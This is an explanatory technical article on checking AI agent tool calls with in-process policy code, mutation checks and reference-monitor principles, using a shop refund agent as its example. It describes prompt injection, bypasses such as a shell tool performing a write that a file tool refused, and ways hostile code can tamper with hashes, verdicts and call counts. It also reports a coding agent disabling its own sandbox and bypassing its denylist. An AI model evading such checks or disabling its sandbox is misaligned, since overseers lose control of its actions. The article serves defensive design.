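# What in-process policy checks on AI agent tool calls protect against, and when policy code needs isolation

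## How an agent's tool call is proposed, checked and run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on what the model writes. The model receives a conversation and descriptions of available functions, called tools, and may respond with a request to use one, such as to look up an order, send an email or pay a refund. An ordinary program, the host application, receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Before running the tool, many host applications run policy code, which checks the request and returns a decision such as allow, deny or ask a person. Developers often write this policy code themselves and run it inside the host application. It catches many mistakes, but determining whether it also stops someone trying to bypass it requires some fairly old ideas about operating systems.

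### One refund, step by step

For example, a customer tells a shop's complaints agent that a lamp arrived broken, and the model proposes `refund_order(order_id "4471", amount 40.00)`. The shop's policy allows refunds up to 50.00, so this one should go through. The name and arguments are only a proposed call until a tool executes it, so no money has moved yet.

| Step | Program that runs it | Credentials within its reach |
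|---|---|---|
| Write the proposed call | The model, on its provider's servers | None for the payment company |
| Parse the arguments | Host application | The shop's payment key |
| Compare the amount with 50.00 | Policy code, here inside the host application | The same key |
| Let the call through or stop it | Enforcement point, here inside the host application | The same key |
| Pay the refund | The tool's function in the host application, which contacts the payment company | The same key, which it sends with the request |

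In the interface that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model proposes a tool call by returning a block with the tool's name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data). The model is given the tool's schema (its name, description and parameter types) but not the code behind it. Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model also doesn't have the payment key, unless a developer has carelessly pasted it into the prompt.

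Parsing creates the object that every later step works on. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the application converts with an ordinary parser. This turns 40.00 from five characters of text into a number inside an object in the host application's memory. Policy code reads that object, and in the simplest programs the tool later receives the same one. A single response can hold several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will, so a check that inspects only the first call misses the rest.

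Policy code only returns a verdict, and the enforcement point is the component that acts on it. In a small application, the agent framework (the library that runs the loop of model requests and tool calls) may call the developers' policy code through a hook, and an `if` statement on the next line runs the tool if the verdict is "allow". Policy code that developers supply this way is called application-owned policy code, and it usually runs with the application's full authority.

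Larger deployments may separate enforcement from policy evaluation. In AWS's guidance for cloud customers, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a gateway enforces the policies and a separate rules engine evaluates them. A call that matches no rule fails, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. The gateway side also handles the tools' credentials. For tools that write to a database or move money, AWS recommends building the "ask a person" verdict into the same path. The workflow pauses, sends an approval request and resumes only after a human responds.

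Once the policy code returns "allow", `refund_order` contacts the payment company with the shop's key. The payment company receives a valid key and a well-formed request, but nothing in the request shows whether policy code ran or whether it approved that amount. The host application then passes the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model outputs no more tool calls. After a "deny", the application usually reports the refusal to the model, which may try something else.

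Some calls never take this route. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the host application normally learns of such a call only after it has finished. The shop can choose whether to enable these tools, but its policy code cannot stop individual calls to them. Other calls go out over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools on other people's servers. In an April 2026 post introducing its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft pointed out that MCP has no built-in policy check before the server executes a call, so anyone who wants one has to add it.

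Writing "never refund more than 50.00" into the model's instructions is not enough to enforce the shop's limit, according to AWS, because an attacker can manipulate the prompt. One notable method is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the data an agent reads as if it were an instruction. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent whose only protection was safety instructions in its prompt, and reported policy violations in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios. The test was small and in-house, and another model might do better. But a spending limit should hold every time, and comparing two numbers in code takes almost no computation.

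OpenAI suggests a simpler measure before any check, which is for the application to supply the arguments it already knows instead of having the model fill them in. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order 4471, the application can supply that order number, so the model can't pass the wrong one. When an agent handles a customer's whole order history, the model still has to supply the order number, and that is the case considered here.

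### What code in one process shares

Four of the five rows in the table fall inside the host application, which the operating system normally runs as one process. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* defines a process as the execution of a program with restricted rights. The kernel, the lowest layer of the operating system, has full access to the hardware. A process needs the kernel's permission to write to the disk or access another process's memory, for example.

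Every process has an address space, its own view of memory. According to *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020), this holds the program's code, a stack for local variables and function arguments, and a heap for data the program creates as it runs. In the shop's process, the address space holds the parsed arguments, the policy code, the limit of 50.00 and, once the application has loaded it, the payment key. Any library the developers import goes into the same space. *The Kernel Abstraction* describes library code as sharing fate with the application, since a problem in either has the same effect.

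Running policy code in its own thread, a separate line of execution within the process, does not change this. Every thread can access the whole address space of its process, according to Microsoft's *About Memory Management*. Windows lets a thread carry its own security context so that it can act on behalf of a particular client, but according to Microsoft's *About Processes and Threads*, all the threads in a process still share its memory and system resources.

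However, a stray or hostile write in one process ordinarily can't reach another process's data, because the addresses a program uses are virtual. The operating system and the processor translate each one into a physical location. In Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's example, address 0 in process A is physical address 320KB, and address 0 in another process would be somewhere else. The processor enforces this separation by running applications in a restricted mode, which blocks dangerous instructions and any memory access outside the process's valid region.

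None of this protects an application from code it has loaded itself. *The Kernel Abstraction* gives the web browser as an example. If the browser had no protections of its own, a script on a page could take control of it and forward the user's passwords to an attacker. All extensible programs that run other people's code have this problem, including agent frameworks with plugins.

### Security boundaries and the reference monitor

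A security boundary is a separation meant to hold against code that is deliberately trying to cross it. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* describes it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The boundaries it lists include the process boundary, which is meant to prevent an unauthorized process from accessing or tampering with another process's code and data. If someone finds a sufficiently severe way to cross it, Microsoft intends to issue a security update.

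The same page lists components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Windows Server Containers, for example, isolate resources but share a kernel, and Microsoft does not intend them for tenants who may attack each other. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one. The same default is sensible for agent software, because a framework's function call to a policy hook looks like a separation in the source code, but nobody has promised that it will withstand an attack.

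*Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects to defining a security boundary by a vendor's promise to defend it, because the boundary ought to exist before the vendor makes that promise. A check can still be useful without being a boundary. The post recalls that Microsoft stopped treating User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for consent before system-wide changes, as a boundary before release because an internal team had shown that it was indefensible. Microsoft shipped it anyway because it still moved applications away from running with administrator rights.

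The standard answer to what a check must do to hold against an attacker dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that commercial systems of the day could not support this, because their designers had assumed a benign environment and included controls only "to contain accidents or errors". In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) added that most systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones, and so rejected the inference that a system able to protect itself from buggy programs is secure.

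The remedy was the reference monitor, the idea of checking every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

1. **It must be tamper-proof.** If somebody can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, its verdicts are worthless.
2. **It must always be invoked.** If the mechanism exempts some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. The property now often goes by the name of complete mediation.
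3. **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The requirements are hard to meet together. Anderson applied them to the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, the monitor contains 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times.

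Ten lines of an agent's policy code that compare an amount with 50.00 are small enough to verify. If they share a process with a framework and a few hundred imported packages, a reviewer has to verify the whole process, because any of that other code could alter the policy code.

The requirements are still in use. The American standards body NIST repeats them almost word for word in a security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but does not include that control in the standard's low, moderate or high baselines. In October 2026, *Ring-0 by Default* applied the requirements to agents and concluded that only defenses outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Hooks that intercept tool calls are outside the model, but they can still fail to cover every way of performing an action. In three command-line agents, the file tool refused a write to a forbidden path,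 but the shell tool then carried it out. The shop would have the same problem if its agent also had a general tool for sending web requests with the payment key attached. A hook outside the model may well still run inside the agent's process, where it is protected from the model's text but from little else.

### Who might cause a wrong call

Anderson began the design of a secure system by stating the threats it must withstand, and added that different threats lead to different models of what "secure" means. If the shop finds a refund it should never have paid, at least five parties could have caused it.

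- **A mistaken developer.** The policy code converts 40.00 into 4000 cents for the comparison and leaves the changed number in the arguments. The tool pays out 4000.00. Nobody meant any harm.
- **A model misled by prompt injection.** A customer's message or a tool's result contains planted instructions. Whoever wrote them can influence which tools the model proposes, with what arguments and in what order, but runs no code in the host application. A working limit stops a refund of 4000.00 and lets through 45.00 for a lamp that arrived intact.
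- **A third-party plugin or library.** The developers installed it, and it executes inside their process. This differs from a malicious MCP server, whose tool descriptions and results reach the model as text. Microsoft warns of such servers entering an agent's tool set under misspelled versions of familiar names.
- **A customer who supplies policy code.** A company that hosts agents for many shops may let each shop upload its refund rules as a program. One of them may be careless, or curious about the other shops' keys.
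- **The machine's operator.** An administrator or cloud provider may be able to read the application's memory or replace the program. Microsoft counts Windows administrators as part of the trusted computing base, the set of everything that must behave correctly for a protection to hold, and so does not promise to protect the kernel from them.

Whether a check is secure depends on which of these parties it is meant to stop. The shop's limit of 50.00, which runs in the host application, can stop a misled model from overspending if the code is correct and every route to the payment company passes through the check. It can't be relied on to stop a hostile library in the same process, and it offers even less protection against the operator.

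Careful designs for agents specify which party they defend against. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a monitor that inspects every tool call, and assumes an attacker who can plant text in tool results and tool descriptions but cannot modify the agent's code, the monitor or the system prompt. Malicious users are out of scope. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules, goes further by including machine-checked proofs for the core that checks each call. Its threat model allows the agent to propose forbidden calls deliberately, but requires that the monitor, and the path from the monitor to the tool, be protected from modification. The proofs do not provide that protection, and an application that loaded such a monitor into the same process as unvetted plugins would lack it.

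## How an in-process check detects changed tool arguments

Of the parties who could cause a wrong refund, the mistaken developer is the one that a check inside the host application handles best. In Python, the faulty conversion to cents might look like this:

```python
def within_limit(args):
    args["amount"] = args["amount"] * 100    # convert to cents
    if args["amount"] <= 5000:
        return "allow"
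    return "deny"
```

The function returns the right verdict for the lamp, but it also overwrites the amount in the arguments. Python passes a function a reference to a dictionary (a collection of named values) rather than a copy, so the function and its caller share the same data. A unit test that checks only the verdict won't catch the mistake. The correct version stores the result in a new variable, `cents`, and leaves `args` unchanged.

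### What frameworks let a hook do to the arguments

Agent frameworks have different rules for how a hook may change a call, so the framework determines whether this mistake costs the shop money.

The *Tool Call Hooks* documentation for CrewAI, a Python framework, tells developers to change the input dictionary in place. If a hook assigns a new dictionary instead, the tool never receives it. The framework therefore can't distinguish an intended edit from an accidental one, since both are writes to the tool's own input. One sample hook trims and lower-cases a search query in place. Another measures how long tools take by storing a `_start_time` value among the tool's arguments and removing it after the tool finishes, so the tool runs with an argument that was not in the model's tool call.

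CrewAI also ignores any exception a hook raises, except the one for blocking calls, and lets the call go ahead. The tool then runs with any in-place edits the hook made before it failed. For example, if a hook converts the amount to cents and crashes before converting it back, the tool runs with 4000.0 even though the hook never returned a verdict.

Hooks can change even more in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit. According to Strands Agents' *BeforeToolCallEvent*, a hook may edit or replace the tool-use object, which includes the tool's name. If a hook changes the name, the framework looks up the tool again under the new one. A hook can also select a different tool directly, and if several hooks do so, the framework uses the tool selected by the last hook to run. A check that compares only the arguments would miss both kinds of change.

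In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Kotlin, the `beforeTool` callback receives a map of arguments and returns either `Continue`, with the arguments the tool should get, or `Break`, with a response that the framework uses instead of calling the tool. Kotlin's `Map` type has no method for writing, so the line that caused the trouble in Python wouldn't compile. A developer can still build a new map with the amount in cents and return it by mistake, but the change is at least visible in the return statement.

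OpenClaw, an agent program that people extend with plugins, goes furthest in separating hook handlers from the tool's input. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, each handler gets an isolated copy of the original event. A handler rewrites the call by returning new parameters, and OpenClaw uses the last set returned. Once a handler requests a person's approval, OpenClaw freezes the chosen parameters, and later handlers can block the call but can't change it.

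| Framework | What the hook receives | How a rewrite reaches the tool | Result of the stray conversion to cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | The tool's input dictionary | The hook edits it in place | The tool refunds 4000.00 |
| Strands Agents | A changeable tool-use object | The hook edits or replaces it | The tool refunds 4000.00 |
| ADK for Kotlin | A map of arguments | The callback returns a map in `Continue` | 4000.00 only if the callback returns the converted map |
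| OpenClaw | An isolated copy | The handler returns `params` | 4000.00 only if the handler returns the converted copy |

The drawback of isolated copies is that handlers don't see each other's rewrites. Suppose one OpenClaw handler changes an amount from 40.00 to 60.00, and the handler that enforces the limit runs after it. The second handler still reads 40.00 and allows the call, so the tool gets 60.00. Isolation prevents accidental writes, but the tool may receive a call that no handler has checked.

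### The mutation check as an algorithm

A mutation check compares the proposed call before and after the policy code runs. A host application can do it in eight steps:

1. Parse the model's JSON text once, into plain data: strings, numbers, true or false, null, lists and dictionaries.
2. Make a deep copy of the tool name and arguments. This is the snapshot, and no other code gets a reference to it.
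3. Serialise the snapshot, which means turning it into text, in a canonical form that always gives the same text for the same value.
4. Hash the text, for example with SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits.
5. Run the policy code on the original object and keep its verdict. Treat a crash or a missing verdict as "deny".
6. Serialise and hash the original object again.
7. If the hashes differ, or the object no longer serialises, reject the call whatever the verdict was.
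8. If the verdict is "allow", run the tool from the snapshot.

The canonical form prevents false alarms by sorting the keys and leaving out optional spaces. Without sorting, a policy function that removes `order_id` and puts it back can change the text without changing the data, because Python dictionaries keep keys in the order they were added.

Python can also compare two dictionaries directly with `==`, which ignores the order of keys. But `==` treats `1`, `1.0` and `True` as equal, so it would miss a policy function that turned a quantity of 1 into `True`. Comparing JSON text would catch this change because the three values are written differently. Comparing the two texts works as well as comparing their hashes, but a hash is short, so the host can put it in a log or next to an approval. A hash doesn't hide the arguments very well, though, since anyone who can guess a small refund amount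 and an order number can hash the guess and compare.

Developers have to make a deliberate choice at step 5, because not all frameworks treat a failed hook as a refusal. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, if a hook that runs before a tool call crashes or returns nothing, the call normally continues to the usual permission checks. To make a failure block the call, developers have to set an option.

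With the faulty function from the start of this section, the check compares these two texts:

```text
before   {"arguments":{"amount":40.0,"order_id":"4471"},"tool":"refund_order"}
after    {"arguments":{"amount":4000.0,"order_id":"4471"},"tool":"refund_order"}
```

The hashes differ, so the host rejects the call and no money moves. The host can detect that the call changed while the policy code had it, but not that somebody confused units of currency. A log entry with both versions of the call is usually enough for a developer to find the faulty line. The customer with the broken lamp has to wait until somebody fixes the code or approves the refund by hand.

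### Why the tool should run from the snapshot

Comparing hashes can detect only changes made between the first hash and the second. If something changes the arguments after that, a tool that reads the original object gets the new value. Running the tool from the snapshot avoids this. The policy code never had a reference to the snapshot, so a stray write can't reach it during or after the check. With the snapshot, it also doesn't matter whether the canonical text captures every detail of the original object.

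Even when the host runs the tool from the snapshot, comparing the hashes gives some assurance that the verdict was about the values the tool receives. In the refund example, the snapshot still holds 40.00, so the host could ignore the altered object and pay the right amount without the comparison. In other cases, the verdict may be about the altered object. Suppose a model mistakenly proposes a refund of 4000.00. The first policy function, wrongly written for amounts in cents, divides the amount by 100 in place. The second compares the resulting 40.00 with the limit of 50.00 and returns "allow". A host that runs from the snapshot without comparing hashes then pays 4000.00, whereas running from the altered object would have paid 40.00.

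The final hash gives only some assurance, because one policy function could change an argument, a second could read it, and a third could change it back before the host computes the hash. A stricter host passes each policy function its own copy of the arguments, as OpenClaw does with its handlers. Copying a few hundred bytes of arguments takes very little time. Where a framework has hooks edit arguments in place, developers can get much of the same protection by registering a single hook that passes a deep copy to each of their policy functions.

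### Shallow copies and frozen dictionaries

The word "deep" in step 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose the shop's tool takes a list of amounts, because the customer is returning a lamp for 40.00 and a bulb for 5.00:

```python
args = {"order_id": "4471", "amounts": [40.0, 5.0]}
snapshot = dict(args)                   # copies only the outer dictionary

for i in range(len(args["amounts"])):   # inside the policy code
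    args["amounts"][i] *= 100

print(snapshot["amounts"])              # [4000.0, 500.0]
```

`dict(args)` makes a shallow copy, so the new dictionary's `amounts` entry still refers to the original list. The policy code changes the amounts in that list to cents and gets a total of 4500 cents, which is within the limit. A tool running from the snapshot then refunds 4500.00 instead of 45.00. Comparing the snapshot with the arguments afterwards wouldn't reveal the change, because both contain the same altered list. A hash computed before the policy code ran would reveal it, because the hashed text doesn't change with the list. `copy.deepcopy` makes a deep copy, which includes a separate copy of the inner list.

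Freezing only the outer object causes the same problem. Python 3.15 introduced `frozendict`, a dictionary whose entries can't be changed. The Python Steering Council accepted the new type in its *PEP 814* decision but described it as "only shallowly immutable", since a program can still modify changeable values inside it. With a `frozendict`, the assignment to `args["amount"]` in the first example would raise an error at the faulty line, which is more helpful than a later hash mismatch. The loop over the list of amounts would still run without an error.

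For plain JSON data, a developer can close this gap by replacing each list with a tuple, Python's unchangeable sequence, and each dictionary with a `frozendict`, at every level. Calling Python's `hash` on the frozen arguments fails if the conversion missed a list, because a list isn't hashable and, as the Python Steering Council noted, a `frozendict` is hashable only if all its keys and values are. This test isn't reliable for arbitrary objects, because instances of ordinary Python classes are hashable by default even though a program can change them.

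A read-only view, unlike a frozen copy, changes when the original does. In a discussion of *PEP 795*, a proposal covered below, one participant posted a dictionary wrapper that refuses writes but shares its data with the original. In the example, a 3 written to the original also appears in the "frozen" wrapper. If a host passes such a view to the policy code, the policy code can't change the arguments by accident, but other code that holds the original still can.

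### PEP 795 and deep immutability in Python

PEP 795, a Python Enhancement Proposal, would add a function called `freeze` that makes an object and everything reachable from it immutable. In the example that accompanied the proposal's announcement, three objects refer to one another, and calling `freeze` on the first makes all three immutable. Calling it on a tool's arguments would make any later attempt to modify them, at any depth, raise an error immediately.

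Python does not have this feature yet. EuroPython's *Immutability* (2026), the programme entry for a talk on 16 July 2026, described the proposal, PEP 795, as "not yet accepted" and mentioned a prototype built on Python 3.15. Python 3.15 came out on 9 October, and the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026) does not list the feature. The newsletter Core Dispatch (2026) does not list PEP 795 among the proposals that changed status between 27 August and 9 October. The earliest release that could include the feature is therefore Python 3.16, whose first test version was expected on 13 October, according to Core Dispatch.

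*PEP 795* is mainly meant to improve sharing between sub-interpreters, according to the proposers' comments in its discussion, rather than to make function calls safer. Sub-interpreters are separate Python interpreters inside one process. They normally have to copy data to exchange it, but they could pass immutable objects directly.

Much of the criticism is about how far freezing spreads. Under the revised design, an object counts as fully frozen only if its type is frozen too. One commenter on *PEP 795 revamped* pointed out that real programs contain types from libraries the caller doesn't control, and that these libraries may be slow to adapt. Another was concerned about C extensions, where other code may freeze an object while a function is running. Checking once at the start that the object is writable isn't enough, so the developer would have to check again before writing to it. In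 the earlier *PEP 795* discussion, a participant objected that people who write library functions that take a list reasonably assume they can append to it.

Few of these objections matter for tool arguments that consist of plain JSON data, although a tool that appends to its own input would break. But the shop doesn't need the feature, because its arguments are an order number and an amount, which are easy to copy. When somebody in the *PEP 795* discussion suggested making a deep copy before freezing, another participant replied that this would remove the benefit of avoiding copies. That benefit matters mainly for large datasets shared between interpreters.

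*PEP 805*, a separate proposal for running Python code safely in parallel, would also let programs freeze objects, but according to its discussion thread, freezing a dictionary would not freeze the objects in it. So the list of amounts could still be changed even if Python adopted the proposal.

### Ordinary ways for a change to slip through

Even without anyone acting in bad faith, a mutation check can pass when the arguments have changed.

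Different values can produce the same JSON text. Python's JSON library writes a tuple the same way as a list, and the dictionary key 1 the same way as the key "1". Developers often also tell the library to convert unfamiliar types to strings. The exact decimal number 40.00 and the string "40.00" then produce the same text and the same hash, but a tool that doubles the amount gets 80.00 from the first and "40.0040.00" from the second. JavaScript's `JSON.stringify` omits properties whose value is `undefined` and writes `NaN` as `null`.

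One way to avoid this is to keep the canonical text as the snapshot and parse the tool's arguments from it in step 8. The tool then receives exactly the information that the hash covers, and parsing also produces a fresh deep copy. The drawback is that every tool has to accept plain JSON data.

Some objects can't be copied. `copy.deepcopy` raises an error for an open file, a network connection or a lock, and a class can define its own copying method that returns the same object. Arguments straight from a JSON parser don't have this problem, but frameworks differ in what they allow afterwards. Strands Agents declares the input to be a JSON value. CrewAI and ADK accept values of any type, so an earlier hook could insert a database connection. The host should reject a call whose arguments can't be copied, because falling back to the original object would disable the protection without warning.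 The tool can get its database connection from its own configuration instead.

A callback may also keep a reference to the arguments and change them later. For example, the policy code might return "allow" but leave a background task running that converts the amount to cents for a sales dashboard. If that task runs between the second hash and the tool call, a tool that reads the original object refunds 4000.00 instead of 40.00. This might happen once in several thousand calls, and probably never in testing. It is called a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it can occur even in a single thread, because a program that handles many customers in one thread can switch tasks whenever it waits for a network reply. Background work in hooks is normal. Anthropic's SDK, for example, has a mode in which the agent continues without waiting for the hook. Running the tool from the snapshot prevents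 this error for the tool's arguments.

The check can also reject calls that are working as intended. CrewAI's timing hook would fail it every time because the hook adds `_start_time` to the arguments. Storing the start time in a separate table, keyed by call ID, avoids this.

### Approvals and intended rewrites

The gap between check and use is longest when a person has to approve the call. The shop's employee may see "refund 40.00" and answer twenty minutes later. CrewAI's sample approval hook builds its question from the current arguments and waits for somebody to type "yes". Hooks run in the order developers registered them, so a hook registered after the approval hook can still edit the argument dictionary, and the tool then runs with arguments that nobody approved. OpenClaw prevents this by freezing the parameters at the first approval request. A host application can do the same by taking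 its snapshot before it asks, then using that snapshot both to write the question and to run the tool. If the question goes to another program, the approval must also still be tied to those exact arguments when it comes back.

Policy code can have a good reason to change a call, such as removing the leading space when the model proposes the order number " 4471". It should return a complete new set of arguments and leave the original untouched. Anthropic requires this of hooks in its SDK, which return a new object in a field called `updatedInput`. This object replaces the whole input, so a hook that returns only the corrected order number loses the amount. The SDK may then reject the call because it no longer fits the tool's schema, which makes the mistake visible.

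The hook's return value also determines what checks the rewritten call gets. If the hook returns "allow" with the new input, the SDK approves the rewritten call automatically. If it returns "ask", the user sees the modified input. If it returns no decision, the modified call goes through the normal permission checks. For a tool that moves money, "ask" or no decision is safer, because with "allow" a single faulty function can both change the amount and approve it.

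A useful record of a rewrite contains the original arguments, the new arguments, the name of the hook and the reason for the change. Strands Agents treats the model's original call ID as authoritative even when a hook changes the tool name or input, so the proposed call can be matched with its result. The change also needs to appear in the model's context. If the policy code lowers a refund from 60.00 to 50.00 and the tool returns only "success", the agent will probably tell the customer to expect 60.00.

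Finally, the host should treat the rewritten call as a new proposed call, with a new snapshot and a new round of policy checks. These rounds can repeat forever if two functions keep undoing each other's changes. A simple solution is to run the functions that may rewrite the call first, then those that only allow or deny it. Any change during the second phase is an error, so the mutation check can be strict. This order also solves the problem with isolated copies, because the function that enforces the limit reads the 60.00 that the tool would receive.

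### What a pass proves

When the hashes match, the object given to the policy code had the same canonical text just before and just after that code ran. If the host also runs the tool from a deep copy it has shared with no other code, the tool starts with the values the host parsed and copied.

Passing the check doesn't mean the verdict was right. A function that compares the amount with 500.00 instead of 50.00 changes no arguments, so it passes every time. The check also can't detect changes made before the snapshot. JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't represent 9007199254740993, so its JSON parser turns an order number with that value into 9007199254740992, and the check passes as long as that wrong number stays the same. The shop avoids this by using text for its order numbers. Policy code can also have effects outside the arguments, such as changing a shared setting or sending its own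 request, and the hashes don't cover those.

All of this assumes that the code in the process may have bugs but isn't written to defeat the check. Policy code written to change the refund could tamper with the snapshot and the hashes directly.

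## Why code in the same process can defeat the check

Suppose the shop installs a package that formats receipts, and the package's author has hidden a few lines of code in it that look for payment software. The host application imports the package, so the hidden code runs in the same process as the mutation check. The author can read the agent framework's source and knows how the check works. The check gives no protection against this package, and neither would a more careful version of it.

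### The argument from shared memory

The check depends on a handful of values and functions, and hostile code would gain something by changing any of them.

| Part of the check | Result if other code changes it |
|---|---|
| The snapshot | The tool runs with values the model never proposed |
| The stored hash | An altered call looks unaltered |
| The comparison | Any two calls count as equal |
| The verdict | "Deny" becomes "allow" |
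| The reference to the tool's function | The approved arguments go to a different function |

The argument then has four steps:

1. All of these parts sit in the host application's memory.
2. Any code running in the process can write to that memory. The operating system grants access to a process as a whole and doesn't know which package an instruction came from.
3. Hostile code in the process can therefore change any part of the check before, during or after its run.
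4. The check passes when nobody has interfered, and it also passes when somebody has interfered competently. So a pass is no evidence that the process is free of hostile code.

Memory protection and language rules usually don't stop code in the same process from altering the check. Programs normally keep their machine code in memory marked read-only, but a process can usually use a system call to make its own memory writable. An ordinary Python program works with objects instead of raw addresses, but Python lets running code replace functions in other modules, as test suites often do. Many packages also include compiled code, to which Python's rules don't apply. Some runtimes, such as WebAssembly engines, do keep a guest program out of their own memory, but an ordinary `import` statement doesn't load a package into one of those.

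Fourth, a passed check may barely change the probability that the process contains hostile code. Suppose the shop estimates the chance of a hostile package in its process at 1 in 1,000. If honest code and competent hostile code both pass nearly every time, the estimate stays at about 1 in 1,000 after one pass or a million. If half of all hostile packages were clumsy enough to fail, one pass would lower it to about 1 in 2,000. But the shop can't know that fraction, and an attacker can test a package against the same open-source framework before publishing it. A failed check is more informative and deserves an investigation, although the cause will usually be a bug.

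Hostile code can bypass the check without touching it. The receipt package shares a process with the payment key, so it could send its own refund request. No model would have proposed that call, and the host would not check it. Even if the snapshot and the hashes were safe, this would break Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked.

### Stronger hashes and signatures

Code that can overwrite the stored hash or the comparison can defeat the check without finding a different set of arguments with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding one by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, which is far out of reach. A longer hash would make that search even harder, but it wouldn't prevent the overwriting.

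Signing the arguments protects them only if hostile code can't read the key. The host could compute an authentication code from a secret key and the arguments before the policy code runs, then verify it afterwards. Without the key, hostile code can't produce a valid authentication code for a refund of 4000.00. But if the key is in the same memory, hostile code can read it and sign whatever it likes. The same holds for a public-key signature whose private key is in the process. Encrypting the key or splitting it into pieces makes it harder to find, but the host has to decrypt or reassemble it in memory whenever it signs something.

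Keeping the key in a separate device stops hostile code from copying it. But if the device signs anything the host sends, hostile code can still get a valid signature for the altered refund. The signature protects the refund only if the component holding the key checks the call against the policy itself, and something outside the process refuses calls without a valid signature.

The same SHA-256 works well when the comparison happens before hostile code can run. Python's package installer, for instance, can compare each downloaded file with a hash the developers recorded earlier. If somebody has swapped the file, the installer stops before the host application ever imports it. (This doesn't help developers who recorded the hash of an already hostile version.)

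Logs have a similar problem. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But code that can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents an authorization gateway that runs on a separate host, and acknowledges that even there, detecting a complete rewrite depends on storing the latest hash somewhere else. If the shop sends each entry to another machine as it goes, hostile code in the process can't alter the entries already sent, but it can still falsify every later one.

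### What freezing does in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has several of these protections. Its policy component uses operating-system terms, with a "kernel" that checks actions and a "user space" for the agent. However, Microsoft's *Agent OS*, the package description, states that the enforcement is Python middleware, that agents run in the same process as the middleware, and that true isolation requires containers.

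After loading their rules, developers can call `freeze()` on the policy engine. The methods for adding a rule or changing an agent's context then raise an error, and no method unfreezes the engine. Freezing also replaces the engine's dictionaries with read-only views, so code that assigns a new permission directly fails too. A mutation log records every attempted change, including blocked ones. Separately, the toolkit hashes each tool's function at registration and checks the hash before every call to catch a wrapper that has replaced the tool.

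GitHub discussion 299, *How AGT defends against agent sandbox escape attacks (Ona/Veto research response)*, by the maintainer imran-siddique, presents these features as a response to March 2026 research by the security firm Ona. According to the discussion, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code bypassed its own denylist and disabled its own sandbox without any adversarial prompting. Freezing blocks an obvious bypass of this kind, in which an agent that can reach the policy engine calls a method to loosen its rules. It also catches accidental rule changes by developers after start-up.

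The same post lists direct manipulation of Python objects among the things the toolkit cannot prevent. Freezing stops only code that goes through the engine's own methods or the read-only views, because those raise the error. The engine, the recorded tool hashes and the mutation log are still ordinary objects in the process's memory.

The data the engine reads is also exposed. Each time it evaluates a rule, the engine receives an execution context, which includes facts such as the agent's identity, the session and the number of calls so far. The adapter that connects the toolkit to an agent framework supplies this context. Microsoft warns in section 22.3 of its draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), that if the adapter and the agent share a process, "a compromised agent could tamper with its own context". For high-security deployments, it recommends evaluating policies outside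 the process or signing the context fields.

The toolkit limits tool calls to ten by default, and the engine denies a call once the count reaches the limit. If hostile code falsifies the count so that it stays below the limit, a frozen engine will still return "allow", even though its rule is intact.

Signing the fields protects some facts better than others. If a login service on another machine signs the customer's identity, code in the host application can't forge a different customer. But the host itself counts the tool calls, so signing that count doesn't make it any more trustworthy than the host. A signature on the context also doesn't protect the verdict after the engine has returned it.

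Microsoft has since moved the policy decision into a compiled core written in Rust, which rules out many memory errors and so makes malformed input less likely to corrupt the core. According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the core keeps no state between calls that could influence a later verdict, and it denies the call if evaluation fails. The host application supplies a "snapshot" of the decision's full context, including the call's arguments, and enforces the verdict. But the Python version loads the core as an extension into the host's process, so hostile code in that process can change the snapshot before it reaches the core or the verdict before the host enforces it.

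The toolkit's middleware can block only the operations that pass through it. In the known limitations on the toolkit's package page, Microsoft states that direct calls to Python's standard functions for opening files or starting programs bypass the "kernel". Some of the toolkit's publicity could give the impression of stronger protection. The toolkit assigns agents to four "execution rings" by trust score, with 900 or more needed for the highest. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Linux and open-source blog, compares these rings to a processor's privilege levels, and a blocked operation to a program trying to access kernel memory. But a processor's hardware blocks that access whichever instruction attempts it, while the middleware can't block calls that bypass it.

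Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* names four trust boundaries: between people and agents, between agents, between agents and tools, and between agents and the platform that deploys them. None of them separates the policy engine from other code in its process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* relies on containers, network policies and access management to catch escape attempts.

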